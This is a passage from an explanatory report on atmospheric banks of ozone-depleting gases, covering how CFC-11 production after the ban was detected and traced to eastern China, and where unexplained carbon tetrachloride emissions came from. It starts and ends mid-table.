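| 1 | 40,000 | 12,500 | 52,500 |
| 2 | 38,400 | 14,000 | 52,400 |
| 3 | 36,900 | 15,400 | 52,300 |
| 4 | 35,400 | 16,800 | 52,200 |
| 5 | 34,000 | 18,100 | 52,100 |
| 6 (factories closed) | 32,600 | 6,900 | 39,500 |

In five years the factories make 250,000 tonnes, but only 77,000 tonnes reach the air. The other 173,000 are still in foam when the factories close. If only 10 per cent escaped during manufacture, 5,000 tonnes would reach the air in the first year, which is about the smallest amount that the global networks can distinguish from their own errors.

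An analyst who sees emissions of 52,500 tonnes in the first year could also conclude that the old bank leaks 5.25 per cent a year instead of 4. Later measurements would test that idea, because a leakier bank empties faster. At a constant 5.25 per cent, emissions would fall to 42,300 tonnes by the fifth year, almost 10,000 less than in the table. To match the table's total without new production, the leakage rate would have to keep rising, reaching 6.6 per cent in the fifth year. That could happen if owners scrapped a lot of old equipment at the same time, so the analyst would need to know what happens to discarded products.

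### How products lose their gas

Lickley, Daniel and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian assessment of chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), hydrochlorofluorocarbon (HCFC) and halon banks*, group products by how quickly they leak. Sprays, solvents and open-cell foam lose all their gas within two years. Large cooling systems that technicians open for servicing typically lose 10 to 20 per cent a year. Sealed refrigerators, sealed air conditioners and closed-cell foam (stiff insulation whose bubbles do not connect) can lose as little as 2 per cent a year.

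The same classification groups fire extinguishers with the large cooling systems, but the range of 10 to 20 per cent applies to the whole group. An extinguisher may hold nearly all its gas until someone uses or services it, so an annual rate makes sense only as an average over many extinguishers.

Estimates of how quickly foam releases CFC-11 have changed. *Banked CFC-11 contributes to an unforeseen emission rise* (Liu, Duan and Ma, 2025) reviews earlier work, including a 1986 rule under which foam was assumed to lose 10 per cent of its CFC-11 during manufacture and 4.5 per cent of the original amount in each of the next 20 years, leaving none. In the paper's own model, insulating boards lose 6 per cent during manufacture and 1 per cent of the remainder each year, so about 77 per cent of the original gas remains after 20 years.

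Because the gas leaks so slowly, most of it is still in the foam when the building is demolished. Nobody knows how much escapes during demolition, and published estimates range from 20 to 100 per cent. Whatever remains goes to landfill with the broken foam and seeps out over decades. Experts also disagree about when demolition happens, and have assumed lifespans of 25, 50 and 75 years for the same kinds of building foam.

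These assumptions matter more than the slow leak from walls. Liu and colleagues estimate that CFC-11 products in use leaked about 13,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2018, while products discarded each year contained up to 65,000 tonnes. At that upper figure, disposal would have emitted 13,000 tonnes a year if 20 per cent of the gas escaped and 65,000 if all of it did. Two analysts with identical sales records could therefore disagree by 52,000 tonnes a year, four times the rise in CFC-11 emissions that scientists announced in 2018.

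Governments can also do most to reduce the leakage at the disposal stage. Shredding foam releases its gas, but soil can break down some of the gas if the foam is buried carefully. Liu and colleagues calculated that if every country had begun in 2025 to destroy 85 per cent of the CFC-11 in discarded foam, this would have cut emissions between then and 2100 by about half. Starting in 2030 would cut them by 42 per cent.

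### Measuring a bank nobody can see

The simplest way to estimate a bank is to add up all the gas ever made and subtract all the gas ever emitted. Suppose factories made 9.5 million tonnes of CFC-11 and 8.5 million have escaped, leaving one million. If production was really 5 per cent higher, the bank is 1.475 million tonnes, almost 50 per cent larger. Lickley and colleagues (2020) found the same sensitivity in the real record. The atmospheric lifetime matters even more, because it determines how much gas must have escaped. Subtraction gave an empty CFC-11 bank by 2010 with a lifetime of 45 years, but a bank of almost a million tonnes with lifetimes from atmospheric models, which averaged 63 years over the whole period.

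Inventories avoid this problem because they are built up from product sales. Their compilers can check the totals against other industry records. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2015) reports broad agreement between one foam inventory and sales data, though the match was poorer for HCFC-22, HCFC-142b and HFC-134a. However, an inventory will omit anything missing from the sales records.

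The treaty's scientific assessments have used both methods. The 2003 assessment used subtraction. The next one took its bank from an inventory, and the later ones started from an inventory for 2008, added reported production and subtracted emissions inferred from atmospheric measurements. The table shows what each implied for CFC-11 in 2018. The bank sizes and leakage rates come from Chipperfield and colleagues, and the last column is their product.

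| Assessment | CFC-11 bank in 2018 (tonnes) | Leakage a year | Implied emissions in 2018 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 112,000 | 12.0% | 13,000 |
| 2007 | 996,000 | 3.3% | 33,000 |
| 2011 | 847,000 | 5.0% | 42,000 |
| 2014 | 912,000 | 4.2% | 38,000 |
| 2018 | 788,000 | 6.0% | 47,000 |

All five figures are well below the 70,000 tonnes that researchers inferred from atmospheric measurements for 2018. Undeclared production explains part of the gap, but errors of this size in estimates of the bank make it hard to say how much.

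Megan Lickley, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and colleagues tried to use all the evidence together. They gave a computer ranges of plausible values for production, manufacturing losses and leakage. It drew a million random combinations and used the bank model to calculate the concentrations each would have produced. The researchers then gave more weight to combinations that came closer to the measured concentrations. This method is Bayesian, like the regional inversions, and produces a range of likely bank sizes instead of a single figure.

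The range of 900,000 to 2,300,000 tonnes that Chipperfield and colleagues cite for the CFC-11 bank in 2018 came from this work. Its upper end is more than twice what the assessments had assumed. The results for CFC-12 differed even more from earlier estimates. The 2018 assessment had concluded that the CFC-12 bank was already empty, which would make almost any continuing emissions look suspicious, but the Bayesian study found that a substantial bank probably remained.

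In *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions*, Lickley, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) estimated the banks together with atmospheric lifetimes, which the team had previously treated as known. They used the fact that atmospheric models with a short lifetime for one CFC tend to have short lifetimes for the others. They estimated lifetimes of 49 years for CFC-11, 85 for CFC-12 and 80 for CFC-113, an old solvent. The usual values are 52, 102 and 93. If the shorter lifetimes are right, more gas has been escaping than most scientists thought.

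The 2022 study went back to fixed lifetimes but covered ten gases. It found that HCFCs make up about 77 per cent of the banked mass, but the halons in fire extinguishers account for 46 per cent of the bank's potential damage to ozone, and CFC-11 and CFC-12 together for another 46 per cent.

The method is sensitive to assumptions about disposal. When the researchers assumed that products release their remaining gas at a fixed age, the estimated CFC-11 bank for 2020 grew by about 25 per cent. This assumption increased emissions at disposal, but total emissions still had to match the air measurements, so the model reduced everyday leakage from about 3 per cent a year to 2 per cent, and more gas stayed in the products.

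The newest inventory, by Liu and colleagues, estimates that the CFC-11 bank held 1,270,000 tonnes in 2010 and 680,000 (range 350,000 to 950,000) in 2025, assuming no undeclared production. It seems to count only products still in use, because the same model projects 890,000 tonnes of emissions between 2025 and 2100, which is more than the 2025 bank contains, and the rest would come from foam in landfill.

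### More gas than anyone reported

Lickley and colleagues let production vary in their model, which usually fitted the air measurements best when production was higher than recorded. The table gives their 2022 estimates for all years up to 2019, excluding feedstock. If the model's assumptions hold, there is roughly a two-in-three chance that each range contains the true figure.

| Gas | Main store | Production above the reported total | Range | Extra production (tonnes) |
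|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | Foam | 12% | 9–13% | 1,146,000 |
| CFC-12 | Large cooling systems | 9% | 7–11% | 1,208,000 |
| HCFC-22 | Large cooling systems | 10% | 6–13% | 1,249,000 |
| HCFC-141b | Foam | 12% | 6–19% | 315,000 |
| Halon 1301 | Fire extinguishers | 24% | 18–32% | 36,000 |
| Halon 1211 | Fire extinguishers | 50% | 41–59% | 137,000 |

For CFC-113 and CFC-115 the model found no significant difference from the records.

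An extra 1,146,000 tonnes of CFC-11 is about as much as some estimates of the entire remaining bank, but it is poor evidence of cheating. The total includes gas made since production began, decades before the treaty required anyone to report, and the figures before 1989 come from an industry survey. Reported production may also leave out gas that escapes inside chemical plants. For halon 1211, an error in the assumed atmospheric lifetime could account for part of the difference.

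The starting assumptions also favoured this result. In the 2020 and 2021 versions, the model could not set production of CFC-11 or CFC-12 more than 5 per cent below the reported total, but it could set it much further above. The researchers reasoned that production is more likely to be underreported than overreported, except in the base year from which the treaty measures cuts, when governments have a motive to exaggerate. This is sensible, but it means the direction of the error was partly assumed. The size of the error is more informative, because the assumptions allowed the model to match the reported totals and its estimates still differed from them.

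### How much the banks can explain

The 2021 study divided emissions in 2014–2016 between old banks and everything else, which would include new production and leaks of feedstock. The figures are in tonnes a year, with 95 per cent ranges in brackets. They do not add up exactly because each is a separate median.

| Gas | Total emissions | From banks | From other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | 77,600 | 54,400 (47,100–61,900) | 23,200 (13,700–35,800) |
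| CFC-12 | 59,300 | 42,700 (24,900–58,900) | 18,300 (−2,300–36,800) |
| CFC-113 | 8,600 | 700 (100–2,800) | 7,800 (4,600–10,400) |

Leaks from banks explain most of the CFC-11 emissions, but the banks would have had to leak 43 per cent faster than the model projected to explain all of them. For CFC-12, the estimated range of emissions from other sources includes zero, so old equipment might account for all the emissions. It can account for very little of the CFC-113, because manufacturers never stored much of that gas in products.

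Using air measurements to estimate leakage risks circular reasoning. If the measurements include emissions from a secret factory, a model fitted to them may attribute those emissions to leaky foam, which would hide the violation. Lickley and colleagues reduced this risk in 2021 by fitting the model only to measurements up to 2010, the year of the global ban, and projecting leakage forward. The projection assumes that the bank's leakage rate stayed constant after 2010.

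Liu and colleagues dispute such assumptions. In their inventory, leakage in China rose from 8,000 tonnes a year in 2008–2012 to 11,000 in 2014–2018, as refrigerators wore out and scrapyards released their gas. They estimate that banks worldwide emitted 43,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2018, and possibly as much as 56,000. The higher figure is much closer to the 69,000 tonnes inferred from atmospheric measurements, and they conclude that other researchers have overestimated undeclared production.

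They are probably right that disposal deserves more attention, and their results weaken any calculation that treats all emissions above a smooth decline as illegal. But they accept that there was some undeclared production, and Chipperfield and colleagues rejected leakage from banks as the cause of the rise in CFC-11 emissions. Emissions also fell suddenly by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, which is hard to attribute to worn-out products because people kept scrapping refrigerators that year.

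Uncertainty about banks also makes it hard to tell when a violation has ended. Global CFC-11 emissions in 2019 were back to about their level before the rise, but leakage from banks should have declined in the meantime. Chipperfield and colleagues estimated that emissions were still 1,000 to 50,000 tonnes above what old products should have released. That range is too wide to show whether the problem was almost over or a large amount of gas remained unexplained.

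For CFC-12, Russell reports that emissions inferred from atmospheric measurements in 2011–2020 were more than eight times those in earlier inventories. Inventories that treat the bank as nearly empty would produce such a gap even if nobody had made any new gas. Regional measurements have not settled whether new production contributed. Ma, Chen and colleagues attribute 22.6 per cent of global CFC-12 emissions in 2024 to China and found no observation-based estimates for that year from any other country.

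Better records of old equipment would help, and the parties have started to ask for them. In November 2025 they asked the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel to report, in time for their 2027 meeting, on how much used and unwanted refrigerant the world holds. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the Panel will draw on national inventories from developing countries, identify plants that can destroy or clean gas from abroad, and estimate the benefits for ozone and climate. The Panel has already warned that its global total will be uncertain. The parties also asked for a separate report on halon stocks. Neither request covers insulating foam, which holds most of the remaining CFC-11.

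## CFC-11: how production after the ban was detected

Scientists had expected the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 to speed up by a factor of 1.5 to 2 after 2002, as the bank of the gas in old foam and equipment emptied. Instead, the concentration fell by a steady 2 ppt a year until 2012, and then by only about 1 ppt a year, although governments were reporting almost no production.

*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) calculates that emissions rose from an average of 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to 67,000 in 2014–2016. This was the first sustained rise in emissions of any of the three most abundant CFCs since the treaty's controls took effect in the late 1980s.

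### Ruling out the lawful explanations

Instrument error was the easiest explanation to exclude. NOAA measures CFC-11 with three separate systems, and all three recorded the slowdown.

Changes in air circulation were harder to rule out, because unusual winds can mimic new emissions. The researchers ran two three-dimensional models of the atmosphere with each year's actual winds. When they used the emissions estimated with their simple box model, the simulated concentrations matched the measurements until 2012 and then fell too slowly. Most of this mismatch went away when they repeated the winds of 2012 in every later year, so part of the rise in the box model's emissions was an effect of the winds. But when they used the actual winds and held emissions constant after 2012, the simulated concentration fell faster than the measured one. Winds could therefore explain up to half of the apparent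 rise in emissions.

The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the hemispheres supported the conclusion that emissions had risen. It grew by half after 2012 but did not grow in any simulation with constant emissions. Other long-lived gases, which the same winds carry, showed no change as large or as lasting.

The remaining possible explanation was that the banks were releasing more gas. If the reported production figures were right, the share of banked CFC-11 escaping each year must have doubled in about 15 years. Demolition could release more gas, but the increase should have been gradual and begun in the rich countries that used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s. In the United States, emissions instead fell between 2008 and 2014. Lickley and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion because their bank model could reproduce the rise after 2012 only when they added unreported production.

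Montzka and colleagues also considered accidental production. Plants that make HCFC-22 can form some CFC-11, but Montzka's team expected the amount to be small and thought the plants would capture most of it. This was a judgement about industrial practice, which the researchers had not measured.

The team's argument by elimination could have missed an explanation, but the team also had some direct evidence of CFC-11 emissions from East Asia. In autumn, winds carry polluted air from East Asia to the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii. Every autumn since 2009, samples rich in HCFC-22 had also been rich in dichloromethane, an industrial solvent, because East Asia emits a lot of both. CFC-11 began to rise and fall with these two gases only after 2012. Hawaii is too far away for anyone to work out how much CFC-11 was coming from East Asia, or from which country.

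The researchers concluded that someone was making CFC-11 without reporting it. Because the ban covered every country by then, they could call this production inconsistent with the treaty without knowing who was responsible.

### Undercover inquiries among foam makers

The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, started looking for the source as soon as the paper appeared, and published *Blowing It* (2018) that July. According to Caixin's *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019), EIA researchers used online trading platforms to contact 25 Chinese companies that made rigid foam or supplied the raw materials. Of the 21 that replied, 18 said they used CFC-11.

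The researchers had posed as buyers, according to a summary of EIA's report. Companies told them CFC-11 was cheaper than the legal alternatives and worked better. Staff at a factory in Hebei, the province surrounding Beijing, said they received warnings of inspections and that workers then hid the materials. In November 2018 EIA reported that tests had found CFC-11 in every foam sample from three Chinese companies.

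EIA found companies that used the gas and learned what they used it for and why they preferred it, which the atmospheric scientists could not have learned from their data. Its evidence on the scale of use was much weaker. EIA claimed that the 18 companies represented "common practice across the industry", but they were not a random sample, and a salesman who thinks a customer wants cheap foam has a reason to say that everybody uses CFC-11. Interviews in 2018 also could not show that use had increased since 2012.

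EIA combined its interviews with market data to estimate that China had emitted 10,000 to 12,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year between 2012 and 2017. It also suspected that manufacturers were exporting the gas already mixed into foam ingredients. China exported more than 500,000 tonnes of these ingredients from 2012 to 2016, but the trade figures do not show whether any of them contained CFC-11.

### Two stations downwind of China

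In May 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues published the first estimate of how much of the rise came from eastern China. They used measurements from Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, and Hateruma, an island in southern Japan. Four research groups analysed the data separately, each with its own inversion system. Together they estimated that eastern China emitted 13,400 ± 1,700 tonnes a year in 2014–2017, which was 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year more than in 2008–2012.

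All four systems showed the largest increases in Shandong and Hebei. The researchers said they could not locate the sources more precisely because of the weather patterns and the small number of stations. They had considered demolition as a cause, but Rigby told Caixin that the rise in eastern China over four or five years was larger than earlier forecasts of demolition's effect worldwide over about 20 years.

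Adcock, Ashfold and colleagues provided another check in *Investigation of East Asian emissions of CFC-11 using atmospheric observations in Taiwan*, using 135 air samples collected in Taiwan in the springs of 2014 to 2018. The CFC-11 concentration was on average 3 per cent above the background and tended to be highest when the air had passed over eastern China. The researchers compared the CFC-11 peaks with those of four other gases whose Chinese emissions others had estimated, and calculated that China emitted 19,000 ± 5,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year. This was about 7,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year more than in 2008–2011.

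The agreement on 7,000 tonnes provides only limited support for that figure. The Taiwan samples began in 2014, so the researchers had to take the earlier emissions from other studies, some of which covered all of China and others only the east. They also traced the air with NAME, one of the two transport models that Rigby's team used. But the two studies used different samples and methods of calculating emissions, and they would be unlikely to both find a large source in the same area if there was none.

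### The part nobody located

The global increase over roughly the same years was 11,000 or 17,000 tonnes a year, depending on the monitoring network. Eastern China's increase of 7,000 tonnes was 64 per cent of the lower figure and 41 per cent of the higher, close to the 40 to 60 per cent usually attributed to the region.

The rest could have come from other parts of China or from other countries. Gosan and Hateruma are sensitive mainly to the east of China, where about 35 per cent of the country's population lives, and the researchers left out areas whose emissions the stations could barely detect. Few regions of the world have a station close enough downwind to detect their emissions. EIA's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* attributed the failure to find the remaining sources to this lack of monitoring. The parties have since taken steps to expand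 the measurements, according to the University of Bristol (2021).

Emissions outside eastern China may also have increased less than the percentages suggest. If the global increase was 13,000 tonnes, plus or minus 7,000, and eastern China's was 7,000, plus or minus 4,000, the increase elsewhere was 6,000 tonnes, plus or minus about 8,000. A second large source is possible but not needed to explain these figures.

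### China's account

The Chinese government accepted that companies had made and used CFC-11 illegally. It disputed the amount.

In a report to the UN Environment Programme in May 2019, China counted 14 cases of illegal production between 2010 and the first half of 2018, and said the authorities had destroyed 84 tonnes of CFC-11. It said such cases were hard to stop because the factories operated in secret, the chemical was simple and cheap to make, and dealers could easily sell it online. In August 2018, after EIA had given it a list of companies, the environment ministry inspected 1,172 businesses. According to Caixin, inspectors found CFC-11 at only 10 of them, and seized 129.9 tonnes of it and 177.6 tonnes of raw materials.

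Local officials had known about the illegal production and use of CFC-11 for years. In 2015 the authorities in Shandong established that one company had made 1,102 tonnes of the gas between November 2011 and October 2012. Two years later, before atmospheric scientists announced their discovery, the head of compliance at the province's environmental office wrote in a Chinese trade journal that many businesses there had illegally bought or used CFC-11 because it was cheap and they ran little risk of punishment.

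When Rigby's study appeared, a ministry spokesman, Liu Youbin, said that earlier investigations had not found large-scale illegal use of CFC-11 in foam, and that the country's polyurethane industry association did not support the study's conclusion. He called for more thorough research and offered the ministry's help. In March 2019, China had invited the researchers who wrote the atmospheric studies to a seminar on carrying out the treaty.

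Chinese scientists made more specific objections. Yao Bo, of the China Meteorological Administration, said there were far too few stations and that the estimate could be wrong by nearly 50 per cent. This was a fair description of the uncertainty, but the paper had already stated it, and even an increase of 4,000 tonnes would have been a serious breach. Yao later co-wrote the Scientific Assessment Panel's 2021 report, in which Chipperfield and colleagues attributed the increase in eastern China to new production and use.

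Hu Jianxin, of Peking University, asked who could be using so much CFC-11. Most of the gas stays in the foam, so emissions of 7,000 tonnes a year would require manufacturers to use tens of thousands of tonnes. Caixin calculated that if a tenth escaped, manufacturers would need 70,000 tonnes a year, more than China's production quota for HCFC-141b, the legal alternative.

This objection depends on the share of the gas that escapes. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) cites industry estimates that 4 to 10 per cent escapes while factories make the gas and 17 to 50 per cent while other factories use it to blow foam. These losses total about 20 to 55 per cent, which would reduce the required production to between 13,000 and 34,000 tonnes a year. Even 13,000 tonnes is about a fifth of the legal quota, a surprising amount to hide, but it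 is no longer larger than the market.

The inspection results are also hard to reconcile with EIA's. Inspectors found CFC-11 at fewer than 1 per cent of the businesses they visited, while 86 per cent of the companies that answered EIA said they used it. EIA's sample probably exaggerated the problem, but the inspections probably understated it, because they took place after weeks of international publicity and at least one factory was used to hiding its materials. If production was between 13,000 and 34,000 tonnes a year, the seizures in August amounted to one to four days' output.

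### The reversal in 2019

By the first half of 2020 the concentration of CFC-11 was falling by 1 per cent a year, faster than either network had consistently recorded since regular measurements began in the 1970s. Montzka and colleagues estimated global emissions in 2019 at 52,000 ± 10,000 tonnes, 18,000 less than in 2018 and similar to the 2008–2012 average.

In the autumn of 2019, CFC-11 levels at Mauna Loa no longer rose and fell with those of the other pollutants. A change in the wind could not explain this, because as much air was arriving from East Asia as before and the other gases still varied together.

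According to measurements from the Gosan and Hateruma stations, eastern China's annual CFC-11 emissions fell by about 10,000 tonnes after 2014–2017, to 5,000 ± 1,000 tonnes in 2019, below the 2008–2012 level of about 7,200 tonnes. The region accounted for 60 ± 30 per cent of the global fall, so emissions probably fell elsewhere too.

So sudden a fall is hard to attribute to old products.

### How much the factories made

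Estimates of total illicit production vary widely because the leakage from old products and the amount of new gas still in foam are both uncertain.

| Estimate | Thousand tonnes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Excess emissions worldwide, 2012–2019 | 120–440 | Chipperfield and colleagues |
| Undeclared production worldwide, average per year, 2013–2018 | 25–100 | Montzka and colleagues (2021) |
| Gas added to banks worldwide by the start of 2020 | 90–725 | Montzka and colleagues (2021) |
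| Gas added to banks in eastern China by 2019 | Up to 112 | Chipperfield and colleagues |

The low estimate of excess emissions assumes that leakage from old products continued to decline at its 2002–2012 rate. The high estimate uses the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's inventory, in which old products leak much less after 2010, leaving more of the measured emissions unexplained.

Over six years, 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year totals 150,000 to 600,000 tonnes. Montzka and colleagues calculated that the figure could be as high as 160,000 tonnes a year, but thought this less likely. Developing countries' combined reported production had peaked at less than 50,000 tonnes a year in the late 1990s, when making CFC-11 there was legal.

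By the same reasoning, one of EIA's estimates looks much too high. The group calculated that illegal CFC-11 use in China from 2013 to 2017 may have created a bank equivalent to almost four billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. At the conversion rate in the same statement, that is over 800,000 tonnes of CFC-11, or more than 160,000 tonnes a year.

The damage to the ozone layer should be small if production has stopped. Chipperfield and colleagues estimated that the extra emissions up to 2019 would delay the layer's recovery by 0.4 to 1.3 years globally and by 0.5 to 3.1 years over Antarctica. CFC-11 still in the illegal foam will add to the delay.

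### Publicity, inspection and the end of production

The usual account gives the credit to exposure followed by enforcement. Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* reported that the studies and investigations had led to the Chinese crackdown. China's foam industry also came under pressure from its own side: EIA reported that the China Plastics Processing Industry Association had started a campaign for companies to boycott illegal blowing agents. In 2019 the government agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise the penalties for illegal producers, even as it rejected Rigby's findings, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*

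The timing mostly fits the idea that detection led to the fall in emissions. The first paper appeared in May 2018, inspectors were visiting factories by August, and emissions fell sharply between 2018 and 2019. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the hemispheres began to shrink around mid-2018, although other changes in the atmosphere make that date uncertain.

Emissions of two other gases suggest that some factories had cut CFC-11 production or closed before anyone outside China announced the problem. A plant making CFC-11 can leak its raw material, carbon tetrachloride, and usually produces some CFC-12 as well, so emissions of both can indicate that a plant is running. In eastern China, emissions of both were higher than expected after 2013, then declined one to two years before those of CFC-11, with sudden drops in CFC-12 in about 2016 and carbon tetrachloride in about 2017.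 If production did fall that early, foam makers went on using up the stocks, and publicity cannot have caused the fall. Chinese environmental inspections might have, since the Hebei factory's staff told EIA about visits by central government inspectors. However, both gases have other sources, so their decline does not prove that CFC-11 production was already falling.

Inspectors found too little CFC-11 to have ended the trade by confiscation alone, but they could have ended it by making it riskier. Foam makers used CFC-11 to save money and could buy a legal substitute, so even a modest increase in the chance of being caught might have persuaded them to switch. An industry insider told Caixin that the crackdown had raised the price of CFC-11 only briefly. By June 2019 the price had fallen again, which could mean either that supplies had recovered or that buyers had disappeared. The low emissions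 that year suggest the second explanation.

Publicity and inspection together most likely explain the fall in emissions. Local officials had known about illegal CFC-11 for years, and occasional prosecutions had not stopped it. The atmospheric studies gave the national government a reason to act on a much larger scale, and EIA gave it the names of companies to visit. Inspectors were needed to close factories, but they had not recognised the scale of the problem on their own. Enforcement in China would not explain any fall in emissions in other countries, though.

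CFC-11 emissions seem to have stayed low into 2020. In the first half of that year, the gas's concentration was falling almost as fast as scientists had projected it would without undeclared production. For later years, CFC-12 provides indirect evidence. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that China's CFC-12 emissions have continued to decline, and a large revival of CFC-11 production would probably have interrupted that decline. The forthcoming 2026 Scientific Assessment has a chapter updating the figures for ozone-depleting gases, according to NOAA.

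## Carbon tetrachloride and minor CFCs: emissions without a reported source

The unexplained gap between emissions estimated from atmospheric measurements and those expected from reported data was larger for carbon tetrachloride than for CFC-11, and scientists had been trying to explain it since the 1990s. Most of it turned out to have causes other than banned production.

Countries' reports for 2007–2012 implied carbon tetrachloride emissions of 1,000 to 4,000 tonnes a year. Analysts calculated those figures by subtracting what factories destroyed or used as feedstock from reported production, and allowing for some leakage. Air measurements implied emissions of 57,000 tonnes a year (range 40,000 to 74,000). In 2012 carbon tetrachloride supplied about 12 per cent of the chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere, nearly as much as CFC-12. Scientists, engineers and industry experts from 16 countries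 met in Switzerland in October 2015 to look for the missing source. Liang, Newman and Reimann (2016) published the results in *SPARC Report on the Mystery of Carbon Tetrachloride*.

### Slower losses to soil and sea

Sunlight in the stratosphere destroys most carbon tetrachloride, but the oceans and soil bacteria also remove some. Each process has its own lifetime, which is how long the gas would last on average if nothing else removed it. The rates of loss add up:

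1/total lifetime = 1/atmospheric lifetime + 1/ocean lifetime + 1/soil lifetime

| Process | Lifetime used in 2014 (years) | Revised lifetime (years) | Share of losses after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight in the stratosphere | 44 | 44 | 75% |
| Ocean | 94 | 210 | 16% |
| Soil | 195 | 375 | 9% |
| **Total** | **26** | **33 (28–41)** | |

For the ocean, the researchers had four times as many measurements as in 2002, from every season and almost every major basin. They also used a lower estimate of how fast gases cross the sea surface, which scientists infer from radioactive carbon left by nuclear tests. The lower estimate alone cut the calculated uptake by about half. For soil, the new lifetime came from more measurements and a better classification of land cover.

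In the one-box formula, the estimate of carbon tetrachloride emissions depends heavily on the assumed lifetime. In 2014 the air contained about 83 ppt of the gas, or 2.26 million tonnes, and the amount was falling by about 28,000 tonnes a year. With a lifetime of 26 years, the annual loss is 87,000 tonnes, so emissions are 59,000 tonnes a year. With 33 years, the loss is 68,000 tonnes and emissions are 40,000, and with the 30 years that NOAA now uses, emissions are 47,000. The lifetime matters more here than it did for CFC-11, because scientists were trying to explain the level of emissions, not a rise in them.

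An earlier revision to the estimated lifetime of carbon tetrachloride had created some of the gap. In 1999 scientists used a lifetime of 35 years, and the industry estimate was only about 17 per cent too low. They shortened the lifetime to 26 years in the 2003 assessment, after a study estimated how much the oceans absorbed. The later revision that helped to close the gap was based on measurements of seawater and soil, which do not depend on anyone's estimate of emissions. No plausible lifetime could remove the gap completely. If emissions had stopped, the gas would have needed a lifetime of 75 to 80 years to decline as slowly as it did in the air.

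The difference in concentration between the hemispheres gave a lower estimate of 30,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year. This method doesn't require the gas's total lifetime, but it does require the northern hemisphere's share of emissions. The researchers took that share, 99.5 per cent, from their new inventory of industrial sources, so the estimate is not a fully independent check on the inventory.

### The factories that nobody had counted

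Chemical plants make dichloromethane and chloroform by reacting methanol with hydrogen chloride and then adding chlorine. Some molecules take up more chlorine than intended and become carbon tetrachloride. Operators can reduce this by-product to about 4 per cent of a plant's capacity.

David Sherry, an industry consultant, compiled the inventory for the SPARC report. He estimated that 35 of these plants made 164,000 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride in 2014, and that five plants making perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent, produced another 39,000. The total of 203,000 tonnes is close to the 200,000 that governments had reported for 2013, so their production figures were fairly accurate. But they had not reported the 13,000 tonnes a year that Sherry calculated was escaping during production, because the treaty's forms did not cover it. Another 2,000 tonnes escaped when factories used or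 burned the chemical.

The report added about 10,000 tonnes a year for old landfills, contaminated ground and accidental formation wherever chlorine meets organic material, as in paper bleaching. This is the weakest figure in the inventory, because researchers scaled it up from Australia, where air measurements indicated emissions of 110 tonnes a year. They assumed that Australia accounts for 1 to 2 per cent of the world's emissions, which gives a global total of 5,500 to 11,000 tonnes a year. A share of 0.5 per cent would give 22,000.

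| Estimate of global emissions (tonnes a year) | Before the 2015 workshop | After |
|---|---|---|
| Air measurements and total lifetime | 57,000 (40,000–74,000) | 40,000 (25,000–55,000) |
| Difference between hemispheres | 39,000 (34,000–45,000) | 30,000 (25,000–35,000) |
| Bottom-up | 1,000–4,000 | 15,000 from industry; up to 25,000 with landfills and other sources |

The gap shrank from about 54,000 tonnes a year to 15,000 or more. The estimates now agree only at the edges of their ranges.

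### Carbon tetrachloride from China and the United States

Regional measurements can show where the inventory falls short.

| Region | Industry inventory, 2014 (tonnes a year) | Air measurements (tonnes a year) | Years measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 2,000 (Europe without Russia) | 2,300 ± 800 | 2006–2014 |
| United States | 1,600 (North America) | 4,000 (2,000–6,500) | 2008–2012 |
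| Eastern Asia | 8,100 (China, Japan and South Korea) | 16,000 (9,000–24,000) | 2009–2016 |

In 2016, Lei Hu and colleagues estimated US emissions of carbon tetrachloride using air samples from NOAA's towers and aircraft. According to SPARC, they found that most of the emissions came from industries that make or process chlorine, rather than from sources spread among the population, such as old household products. The mapped emissions resembled the distribution of chlorine plants, but Hu's team could not tell their emissions apart from those of other chemical plants nearby.

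The estimate for eastern Asia comes from *Continued Emissions of the Ozone-Depleting Substance Carbon Tetrachloride From Eastern Asia* (Lunt and colleagues, 2018). Most of the gas came from eastern China, where emissions did not fall between 2009 and 2016, although an earlier inventory had predicted a large drop after the 2010 ban. The paper also reports signs of one or more new sources in Shandong after 2012.

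CFC-11 emissions rose in Shandong in the same years, so some of the carbon tetrachloride may have leaked from illegal CFC-11 production, as *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* suggests. Lawful plants can still explain much of the global total.

CCl4 emissions continued after the CFC-11 episode. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimates them at 7,600 ± 1,700 tonnes a year, based on about 12,000 air samples from two sites, and suggests machinery and chemical manufacturing as possible sources. That is less than half of Lunt's central estimate, but Lunt's estimate covered a larger region and used different stations, so the two figures do not establish how far emissions fell.

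Global emissions were still tens of thousands of tonnes a year in 2023. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) attributes 21,000 tonnes of the 2022 emissions to old sites and unexplained sources combined, twice the allowance in the 2016 inventory.

### Five CFCs that should have been disappearing

In 2023 a team led by Luke Western reported that emissions of five little-used CFCs had risen between 2010 and 2020, the decade after the global ban. Weighted by ozone depletion potential, their combined emissions grew from the equivalent of 1,600 to 4,200 tonnes of CFC-11 a year. These emissions were too small to delay the ozone layer's recovery much.

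Making HFCs probably accounts for the rise in three of the five:

| Gas | Probable origin |
|---|---|
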